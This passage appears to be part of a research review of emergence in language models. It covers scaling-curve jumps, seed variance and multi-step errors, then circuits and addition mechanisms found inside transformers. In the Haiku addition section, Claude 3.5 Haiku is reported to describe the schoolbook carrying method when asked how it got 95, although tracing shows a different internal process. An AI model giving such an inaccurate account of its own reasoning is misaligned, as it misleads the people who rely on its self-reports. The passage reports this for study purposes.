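If b is 0.1, a model whose loss above L₀ is 10% too high needs about 2.6 times as many parameters to reach the threshold. The definition also allows a single model to gain an emergent ability partway through training. Much of the evidence is of this kind, since most of the better-than-guessing results on the four difficult tests come from repeated tests of the three main models.

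The result is a kink in the curve rather than a vertical jump, though it could look like a jump on a graph with only a few model sizes. The kink is harder to forecast because the 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on the four tests, and there was no sign in those scores that it would come at a loss of 2.2. Another developer can't reuse that number, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

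The experiment measured only outputs and probabilities, so it is unclear whether anything changed in kind at a loss of 2.2. GSM8K requires several written steps and an exact final answer, so compounding errors could explain part of the flat stretch in its scores. Du and colleagues did not rescore it with a continuous metric.

### When loss is a poor guide

Two models with nearly the same loss can still differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who took Llama 2 7B, a mostly English model, and continued its training in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version only on the new language and another on a mixture with 20% English. Both reached almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the per-token loss) on text in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque,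 the version trained with some English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never showed a similar rise.

The difference seems to come from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested it with puzzles that contain no natural language, such as finding the largest number in a list after seeing a few solved cases. The version without English lost almost all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the other kept more than 94% of it. The loss on Basque text did not reflect this difference.

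Berti and colleagues overstate this result when they say it directly contradicts the loss-based account. Du and colleagues claimed only that loss predicts performance when the training text is fixed, and here the two versions were trained on different text. The result does limit how widely Du and colleagues' finding applies, because developers often change their training data, and two models with equal loss on one kind of text may have learned very different things from the rest.

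The loss itself can also change abruptly. In another experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the share of biographies was below a critical value, a model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times, but above that value it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text. These results are an exception to the assumption behind p^L that the loss on a task changes smoothly with scale.

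Their explanation treats the model as having a limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces the loss most. Suppose the loss on web text for a model of size M is AM^(−α) + C. Using a little more capacity for web text then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)), which shrinks as the model grows. At some size, extra capacity reduces the loss more if it is used for the biographies, and the model starts to learn them. The critical share of biographies in the mixture also falls in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). With α = 0.3, for example, a model ten times larger needs about a twentieth of the share.

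So a sharp transition can still follow a formula. If the formula holds, a developer could measure the threshold in small models and extrapolate to large ones, even though the small models would all score close to zero at the original mixture.

### One training run per size

On most scaling curves, each point comes from a single training run. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens with hundreds of seeds at every model size.

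Zhao and colleagues used transformers small enough to train in a few hours. They trained some to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether the models had learned a method that works beyond the training lengths. The models wrote their answers in reverse order, which makes carrying easier, and received hints about the position of each digit. At each size, the researchers trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. They also trained 250 per size on a simpler task, counting from one number to another.

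At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models became wider or deeper, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs (those with more than 20% accuracy) mostly rose gradually. A curve with one run per size can therefore jump because one run happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed.

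Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a developer trains one model at each size. In 57% of cases, every model up to some size will fail and every larger one will succeed, producing a clean jump. In another 41%, at least one model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Two developers could easily report the jump at different sizes, although the underlying chance of success rises in equal steps.

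The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, so the split is not an artifact of the metric. For each test sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged these values over all the sums. This measures how bad the worst digit is without imposing a cutoff.

There was also one truly abrupt change with size. The smallest models all failed, but some runs succeeded once models had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. This threshold was at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

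Averages across runs can also mislead. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. The successful runs (here those above 50% accuracy) kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at middle widths.

### Two groups in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued its training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 different random resets for each mixture.

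With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most models scored close to zero on MMLU because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more, and with more than 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%. The models at 10% also split into two groups in the loss (p < 0.001), while their ordinary training loss formed a single group.

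These results show less than the arithmetic ones, because a model could join the successful group by guessing once it had learned to name one of the four options. The experiment also began with a model that had already learned a great deal, compared only two sizes, and varied mainly the share of MMLU questions. It shows only that chance can determine whether a model learns an answer format. Nobody has trained enough models of GPT-3's size to find out whether it would have failed at addition with another seed.

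A third experiment gives better evidence of a change in kind. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The models could get every training question right either by moving the first auxiliary verb or by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Only the second rule is correct English. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different results. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

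With three layers, most models scored around 70%, which means they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. A model scores 0% only by applying the wrong rule every time, so the larger models had each settled on a rule, and the seed influenced which one. The test shows this change in kind without any look inside the model, because the two rules give different answers on the test sentences. Most benchmarks are not designed to distinguish between methods. A rise in MMLU accuracy from 25% to 60% could come from a new method, more knowledge, or both.

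### A jump at the last step

Besides chance or a new ability, a jump in scores may come from errors that build up over several steps. Son, Ko and Choi (2025) argue that this explains a jump on their own benchmark in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*. The benchmark has two parts with 50 questions each. One part asks for dates. A typical question gives a Korean holiday, says that someone's birthday was two days earlier, and asks for the lunar-calendar date three days after that birthday. The other part asks for a person's zodiac animal, which the model has to work out from clues about age in a conversation.

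Son and colleagues tested 20 models and reported scores near zero below 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, with a steep rise beyond that. The threshold is doubtful because the first model past the rise, Qwen2.5-14B, used less than a tenth of that compute by their own formula (six times parameters times tokens). It had 14 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which gives about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

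The program that generated the questions could also generate the correct steps, so Son and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with these steps and find the first mistake. They then fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five best models. The line predicted the results of those five for every intermediate step, but not for the last one. Since the last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, they concluded that the jump probably came from accumulated errors and that smaller steps would show steady improvement.

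Their own figures don't fully support this. The score at each step counts only the questions on which a model has made no mistake so far, so the second-to-last score already reflects nearly all the accumulated errors, yet it was predictable. Dividing the final score by the second-to-last score shows what happens at the last step alone. The table gives this ratio for ten of the models.

| Model | Date: correct before last step | Date: correct at the end | Date: last step passed | Zodiac: last step passed |
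|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 4% | 13% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 4% | 13% | 71% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 24% | 6% | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 10% | 31% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 32% | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 28% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 34% | 71% | 100% |
| o1 | 60% | 34% | 57% | 100% |

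On the date questions, the last step is to convert a date to the lunar calendar. All four Qwen models passed it rarely or never, while DeepSeek-V3 passed it four times out of five. Accumulated errors cannot explain that difference, because the calculation includes only questions on which the model had made no earlier mistake. On the zodiac questions, the Qwen models improved from 0% to 43%, 57% and 71% as they got larger, which looks like gradual progress after the initial jump. These percentages are based on 15 questions or fewer for each Qwen model, so small differences mean little.

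### Families and releases

The contrast on the date questions is not evidence of scale emergence, because it is between releases from different developers rather than sizes within one family. DeepSeek-V3 differs from Qwen2.5-72B in its data, design and training, and the compute axis cannot separate these differences from scale. OpenAI's o1 also does extra computation when it answers, which does not count as training compute.

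Comparing released models can also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues report an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models on six tests and the other with 4,569 models on six harder tests. None of the 12 tests showed a sharp jump with model size. The curves were smooth and often wavy, and on three of the harder tests performance fell among the largest models. This is good evidence against a single size at which all models acquire a given ability, but it reveals little about individual model families. If ten families each jump at a different size, their average rises gradually, as the average over 200 seeds did.

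### One ability behind many curves

The dozens of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed may not be separate events. Lu and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues summarize, tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which depends on formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent reasoning abilities come from in-context learning.

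If this claim is right, large models gained one new ability, learning from the prompt, which raised scores on many tasks at once. That leaves open whether in-context learning itself appears suddenly or could have been forecast. The Basque experiment supports the importance of in-context learning, since the model that lost it never improved on the tests. But it cannot fully explain the threshold at a loss of 2.2, because Du and colleagues also gave their models solved examples for trivia and reading comprehension, and those scores rose from the start. Something else must have held back the exam and math scores, perhaps the difficulty of the questions, as Du and colleagues suggest.

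Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion still applies, because models released since then score far higher on reasoning tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 96.4% on GSM8K. These scores show that the old results can't be used to judge what current models can do. But the newer models had better data and more elaborate training as well as more compute, so their scores don't explain why the older models improved when they did.

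### Why forecasts fail even when the loss is smooth

Multiple-choice grades are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which are not part of the loss on the correct one. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of 0.01, with the rest going to other words. A medium-sized model gives the correct option 0.1 and one wrong option 0.15. A large model gives them 0.4 and 0.2. The loss on the correct option falls steadily, from 4.6 to 2.3 to 0.9, but the small model can only guess, the medium one picks the wrong answer, and the large one picks the right answer.

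Du and colleagues cite Xia and colleagues (2023), who found that the perplexity of the correct option fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and the two separated only near the end of training. To forecast accuracy, a researcher therefore has to predict how probability will be divided among all the options, which the average loss does not show.

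The gap between right and wrong options can give earlier warning than accuracy. In the Basque experiment, the model trained without English immediately began to lose its ability to tell them apart, but the decline was not large enough to change its choices, and therefore its accuracy, until around step 3,000.

Sorting questions by difficulty also helps with forecasting. According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo (2024) found that as models grow, performance on hard questions often gets worse before it improves, while performance on easy questions rises, dips and rises again. These trends can cancel out, so the overall score looks flat until both turn upward, when it seems to jump. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions and combined them into a forecast. On MMLU, a Persian question set and arithmetic, this predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve fitted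 to the total score. This partly answers Wei's complaint that smoother measures had not produced useful forecasts. However, the method needs existing results to sort the questions by difficulty, and most of the tests were multiple choice.

Another way to predict when an ability will emerge is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on one task. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Snell and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on a task can make an emergent ability appear at a smaller scale. The smaller models may have had enough capacity for the task but too few examples of it in their training text. If so, a developer could fine-tune a series of small models with different amounts of data, measure how the scale at which the ability appears changes, and estimate what that scale would be without fine-tuning. The biography results suggest the same trade-off between model size and the frequency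 of examples, since small models learned the biographies only when the mixture contained more of them.

None of these methods removes the variation between seeds. If the same recipe succeeds in 70% of runs, the best possible forecast for the next run is a 70% chance of success. Measuring such a rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 80 runs at a single size. Zhao and colleagues could do that for a six-layer transformer, but no developer is likely to train 80 copies of its largest model.

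## How behavior arises from interacting parts inside one trained model

A small circuit of attention heads is a good example of compositional emergence, the other sense of the word. The circuit is in a transformer simple enough that researchers can work out much of its calculation from its parameters.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers that had attention heads but no MLP neurons, and at most two layers (GPT-3 has 96). In a transformer, each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each head adds its output to that list. Heads in later layers take their input from the same list, so an earlier head can influence a later one through what it adds.

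An attention head determines where to take information from and what to copy. To determine where, it computes a query from the current position and a key from each available position, then puts most of its attention on the position whose key best matches the query.

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which a model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name comes up again and the model has reached the second "urs", the right prediction is "ley". The circuit makes it in three steps:

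1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, adds information to every position about the token just before it. The position of the first "ley" now carries a mark that means "preceded by urs".
2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, computes its query from the current token, "urs", and its keys from the marks. The best match is the position of the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

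In simplified form, the induction head's attention from position i to position j depends on the score

s(i, j) = x_iᵀ W x_{j−1},

where x_i is the vector for the token at position i and W is a matrix that makes the score high when the two tokens are the same. Without the previous-token head, the score could only use x_j, the token at position j itself. The first head's whole contribution is to replace j with j − 1. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head changes the keys of another.

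A model with one layer can't do this. Its heads can learn fixed associations, such as raising the probability of one word when another came earlier, but they can't look up what followed the current token last time. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. (These heads also form abruptly during training, but that is a separate matter from how a finished circuit works.)

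The induction head uses the marks that the previous-token head supplies, so removing either part should stop the behavior. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in detail, a single first-layer head supplied the marks for several induction heads. The second part is therefore the whole group, and removing just one induction head might have little effect.

The evidence for the circuit came largely from the parameters. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the heads' matrices together to measure how strongly each second-layer head takes in the output of each first-layer head, and only one first-layer head stood out. (They later corrected an error in their original diagram of these connections, which a software bug had caused.) They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is useless. The induction heads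 still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

Ablation can miss a circuit like this if it leaves the circuit's effect in place. In one test, Elhage and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern, then forced the model to reuse those patterns while they removed some of the heads' outputs. They wanted to measure how much the model gained from information copied by one head and then copied again by another, and they found that it gained little. But the previous-token head acts on the induction heads through K-composition, which changes where they attend. The test held attention fixed, so, as Elhage and colleagues emphasize, it provides no evidence about K-composition.

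### Four measurements for two parts

To measure how much two parts depend on each other, a researcher needs the model's performance under four conditions. Let f(A,B) be performance with both parts intact, f(A) with A intact and B removed, f(B) the reverse, and f(neither) with both removed. The rest of the model stays in place throughout. The interaction effect is

I = f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

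This definition reverses the sign of the earlier one because it measures performance instead of points lost. Parts that depend on each other now have a positive interaction effect, and parts that can replace each other have a negative one.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A model continues repeated sequences correctly 90% of the time. With only the previous-token head it manages 2%, with only the induction heads 3%, and with neither 2%. The interaction effect is

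0.90 − 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.87.

The intact model does 88 percentage points better than the model with neither the previous-token head nor the induction heads. The previous-token head alone contributes none of those points, and the induction heads alone contribute one. The other 87 require both.

The measured interaction between two parts, A and B, also depends on which other parts are intact. Suppose the model can answer only after a third part, C, acts on the output of A and B. The model scores 0.9 with all three parts and 0 if any is missing. With C in place, the interaction effect between A and B is 0.9. With C removed, the model scores 0 whether it has A, B, both or neither, so the interaction effect is also 0. Someone who tested A and B in a model without C would conclude that they don't interact.

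Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty-eight neurons form 378 pairs but more than 268 million subsets. Researchers therefore usually remove whole groups, so they can calculate interaction effects only between groups they chose themselves.

### The scoring problem returns

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that the choice of metric can create a jump on a scaling curve. The choice of metric can also create an interaction between parts inside one model. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time with neither of two parts, 30% with either one alone and 90% with both. The table gives these four results on four scales, with a higher number always better.

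| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −2.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 2.20 | +1.69 |
| Minus the average number of tries per correct answer | −10 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −1.11 | −4.44 |

The parts seem to depend on each other when performance is measured as the probability of success. The interaction effect is exactly zero when measured in log probability, because each part triples the chance of success whether or not the other is present. The parts seem partly redundant when performance is measured in tries per correct answer, because adding A saves 6.7 tries if B is missing but only 2.2 if B is present.

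Exact-match scoring can have the same effect. Suppose accuracy per token is 0.5 with neither A nor B, 0.7 with either one alone, and 0.9 with both. Each adds 0.2 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction effect per token is zero. On five-token answers with independent errors, the exact-match scores are 0.03 with neither, 0.17 with either one alone, and 0.59 with both. The interaction effect is now about 0.29, all of it due to the scoring rule.

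Psychologists faced this problem long before researchers began ablating language models. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed experiments that measure the probability of a response, such as recalling a word, to learn about something unobserved, such as the strength of a memory. He argued that the measured probability is interesting only for what it reflects about the unobserved quantity, so conclusions about interactions require some account of how one maps onto the other. An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps all the scores in the same order makes it disappear. The interaction in the table is removable because taking logarithms of the scores makes it disappear.

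Other interactions survive every rescaling of this kind. To see which, let g be any increasing function of the score and regroup the formula:

I = [g(f(A,B)) − g(f(B))] − [g(f(A)) − g(f(neither))].

The first bracket is the effect of adding A when B is present, and the second is the effect when B is absent. If A helps when B is present but has no effect or does harm when B is absent, the first bracket is positive and the second is zero or negative, so the interaction effect is positive for every g. With four scores, an interaction is nonremovable exactly when the effect of at least one part changes direction or disappears depending on whether the other part is present. If each part always helps, even by unequal amounts, some g will remove the interaction.

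The invented induction scores pass this test. Adding the previous-token head left performance at 2% without the induction heads but raised it from 3% to 90% with them, so no order-preserving change of scale can make the effects of the two parts additive.

If the previous-token head alone had scored 2.1%, the interaction would technically be removable, but only on a scale where the step from 2% to 2.1% counts as much as the step from 3% to 90%. Nobody has a reason to use such a scale. A more practical worry is that a test too small to register rare successes could show zero both with and without A, which would make the interaction look nonremovable when it may not be.

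In a transformer, log-odds are a reasonable default scale for measuring interaction. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and the last step turns the total into one score per possible token, called a logit. The probabilities are computed from these logits. If only two answers are possible, the log-odds of the right one is its logit minus the other's. Two parts that contribute independently to that difference should therefore have no interaction effect in log-odds, apart from complications such as the rescaling that transformers apply between layers. On this assumption, the parts in the table should have raised the model from 10% to about 62%. It reached 90%, which suggests that one of them changes what the other does.

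### Adding 36 and 59

Addition gives a better idea of how parts interact in models that people actually use. A simple neuron can't add on its own, as researchers at Anthropic showed with a short argument. Such a neuron computes a weighted total of its inputs and is active if the total is positive. When the inputs carry the two numbers separately, the total for a + b has the form u(a) + v(b), so

total(1,4) + total(2,3) = total(1,3) + total(2,4),

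because both sides contain the same four terms. A neuron that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive. It must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose answers are 4 and 6. No neuron of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs other parts in between.

Anthropic's researchers found such parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, when they traced how it completes 36 + 59. They first trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs with features that people can interpret more easily, then worked out which of those features had contributed to the answer. Two main paths ran in parallel:

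- On the magnitude path, features for roughly 36 and roughly 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that particular combination, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5".

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

They then suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in Haiku itself. The last-digit path broke down, the magnitude path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had used the remaining 9 twice. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so this explanation is incomplete.

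Some of the same features work outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

An idealized version of the two paths shows why the choice of parts to compare matters. Suppose there are 200 possible sums and the model guesses among those its paths haven't ruled out. The magnitude path alone leaves ten candidates, and the last-digit path alone leaves the 20 that end in 5. The model is right 0.5% of the time with neither path, 10% with magnitude, 5% with the last digit and 100% with both. The interaction effect is 0.855 when measured in probability. Because each path divides the number of candidates by a fixed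 factor, the effect is exactly zero when measured in logarithms, which makes the interaction removable.

Within the last-digit path, by contrast, the two digits have an interaction effect that no order-preserving rescaling removes. A model with only the 6 from 36 has to guess the last digit of the sum, and is right 10% of the time. The same is true with only the 9 or with neither digit, but with both it is always right. The interaction effect is therefore 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. On this reading, the strongest case for compositional emergence in addition is the small step that combines the two digits, rather than the more striking way the two paths together produce an answer.

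These traces describe individual sums in detail but don't show what percentage of Haiku's addition they explain. Even with 30 million features, the imitation network reproduced the outputs of Haiku's MLPs with a normalized error of about 22%. Haiku's own account can't replace the tracing, because when someone asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

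### Circles and clocks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They tested three freely available models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In all three, the activations for a number a fit a pattern made of one straight line and four circles:

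h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each circle represents the number's remainder after division by T. On the circle with T = 10, for instance, 6, 36 and 96 are all at the same place. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalized helix, since a line combined with a circle makes a spiral.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models represent numbers as helices and add them by rotation, as on a clock face. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 is at 324. The angles add to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. When GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring their helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix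 for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a different sum, then replaced its activations for the first number with those from the original sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Using the nine-term helix instead of the real activations raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not the only way these models represent numbers.

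GPT-J could still complete 80% of the addition prompts with only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, working normally and all the others fixed at their average activation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those 4,587 neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real values.

The missing piece is the one where the numbers combine. The rotation could use the identity

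cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

whose products are a textbook interaction, since neither factor determines the result alone. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. They showed that the helices for a and b go into certain layers and that the helix for a + b comes out, which is weaker than showing how one becomes the other. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

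### A collection of rough rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a different account, in which models have no general procedure for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is one or a few neurons that respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result and promote answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 counts as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6. The numbers it promotes most include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891. A neuron like that can't produce reliable answers alone, but many such neurons together can if they promote the same correct answer and different wrong ones.

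This account overlaps with the clock account. A neuron tied to the circle with T = 10 implements a rule about last digits, and one tied to T = 2 implements a rule about odd and even numbers. In both accounts, many imprecise parts together narrow down the answer, as the two paths in Haiku do. The accounts differ on whether those parts belong to one orderly procedure. If models rotate numbers, the same rule should cover combinations that were rare in training, whereas separately learned patterns could have gaps. Some features in Haiku also fit circles poorly, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

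### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, got closer to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. To answer the August question, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle of 12, even though earlier work had shown that it represents months on such a circle.

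Feucht and colleagues located the addition by swapping information between questions. When they replaced the starting month with one from another question just before the MLP in layer 18, the answer changed accordingly more than 95% of the time. When they made the swap just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had already begun to combine the month with the number of months to add.

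They then identified 28 of that MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, whose output goes mainly into the part of the activations that carries the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the MLP's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. Most errors in the second test were on sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the selection had excluded some neurons for the larger circles.

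These figures show that the 28 neurons are important, but not that they interact with the rest of the layer. The interaction effect also depends on the score with the whole MLP removed. If that score were 15%, the interaction effect between the 28 neurons and the others would be 0.95 − 0.86 − 0.24 + 0.15 = 0, and the two groups' contributions would simply add up.

The 28 neurons fall into separate clusters for circles with T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activations in a fixed direction on its cluster's circle, by an amount that depends on the two numbers. The pushes in a cluster add up to an arrow that points at the remainder when the sum is divided by T, though no single neuron has to point there. For 18 + 4, the arrows point to 0 on the circle with T = 2, and to 2 on the circles with T = 5, 10 and 20.

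The step that combines the two numbers is partly visible inside single neurons. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted totals rather than using one, so the argument that a simple neuron can't detect a sum does not apply to them. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one total that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the amount to add. In one of these neurons, one total responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Multiplying them gives a strong response only when both conditions hold. On ordinary sums, however, both totals in every neuron depend on both numbers, so their roles are less clearly separated.

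A circle with T = 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers up to 100, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle with T = 2, neighboring numbers are on opposite sides. Two of the 28 neurons handle this odd-or-even distinction. When Feucht and colleagues set just those two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

The circles are only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by moving its activations to a new position on each circle, but only if they also enlarged the circles tenfold. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by Goodfire, the interpretability company where the work was done, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The work covers one model and does not yet explain how that model turns 14 into February.

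Feucht and colleagues found a small number of neurons, whereas Baeumel and colleagues' circuits for three-digit sums included about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer. The two studies also used different criteria. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons by where their output goes, and Baeumel and colleagues chose them by their activations. The size of a circuit depends on the criterion for including a neuron, what the circuit has to do, and the model.

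### Needing several parts is not the same as being inexplicable

A behavior can be predictable from the parts even when they interact strongly. In the induction circuit, the interaction effect should be large and nonremovable, yet anyone who knows what the two kinds of head do and how they connect can predict that the model will continue a sequence of random tokens it has never encountered. A list that described the heads separately would leave out the fact that one supplies the other's keys. This is a problem for enumerative safety, the hope of certifying a model by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous.

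A model can also be hard to understand because it has so many parts, even if they interact little. Elhage and colleagues broke down their one-layer transformers into contributions from separate heads, which add up to the model's logits. They compare understanding a model this way to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. How the calculation works is clear, but it contains far more associations than anyone can keep in mind.

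Addition in large models is somewhere between these cases. Researchers have not yet isolated how GPT-J combines its two helices, but this does not mean the step cannot be analyzed. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues replaced the activity of thousands of neurons with positions on a few circles, a form of coarse-graining, and could still predict much of what the model would do. They reasoned that if the model uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, inserting its internal result for 6 + 8 into any such question should produce "February". For months, such transfers worked about as often as the model answered correctly without intervention.

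Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues also tested transfers in the other direction, moving the model's internal result for questions like this into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. This revealed that it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, which its answers alone could not show.

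## How composing parts can make an ability appear suddenly

The one real link between the two senses of emergence is that interdependent parts can cause a steep rise on a scaling curve. If a task requires several skills at once, a model's score can stay low while every skill gradually improves, then climb quickly once all of them are good. Suppose each skill works on a given question with probability q, independently of the others. A task that needs three skills then succeeds with probability q³, and one that needs ten with probability q¹⁰.

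| Each skill, q | Three skills needed | Ten skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

With three skills, the joint ability rises from 0.13 to 0.73. The first step adds 9 percentage points and the last adds 22, so the curve gets steeper but doesn't really jump. With ten skills, the joint ability stays close to zero for most of the range, and about 70% of the rise comes in the last step.

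As with errors on tokens, the result depends on whether the skills fail on the same questions. If all the failures coincide, the joint score follows the individual skills and the curve doesn't steepen.

### Factors in the answer and factors in the model

The formula q³ has the same form as p^L, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right. Three tokens whose accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 also give a score that rises from 0.13 to 0.73. But p is multiplied across tokens because the scoring rule gives no credit for a partly correct answer, while q is multiplied across capacities inside the model because the computation fails if any of them fails.

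The question "what month is six months after August?" separates the effect of exact-match scoring from the effect of composing steps. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B converts the month to a number, adds 6 and converts the sum back to a month. If the answer is a single token, exact match doesn't multiply accuracies across tokens, but all three steps still have to work.

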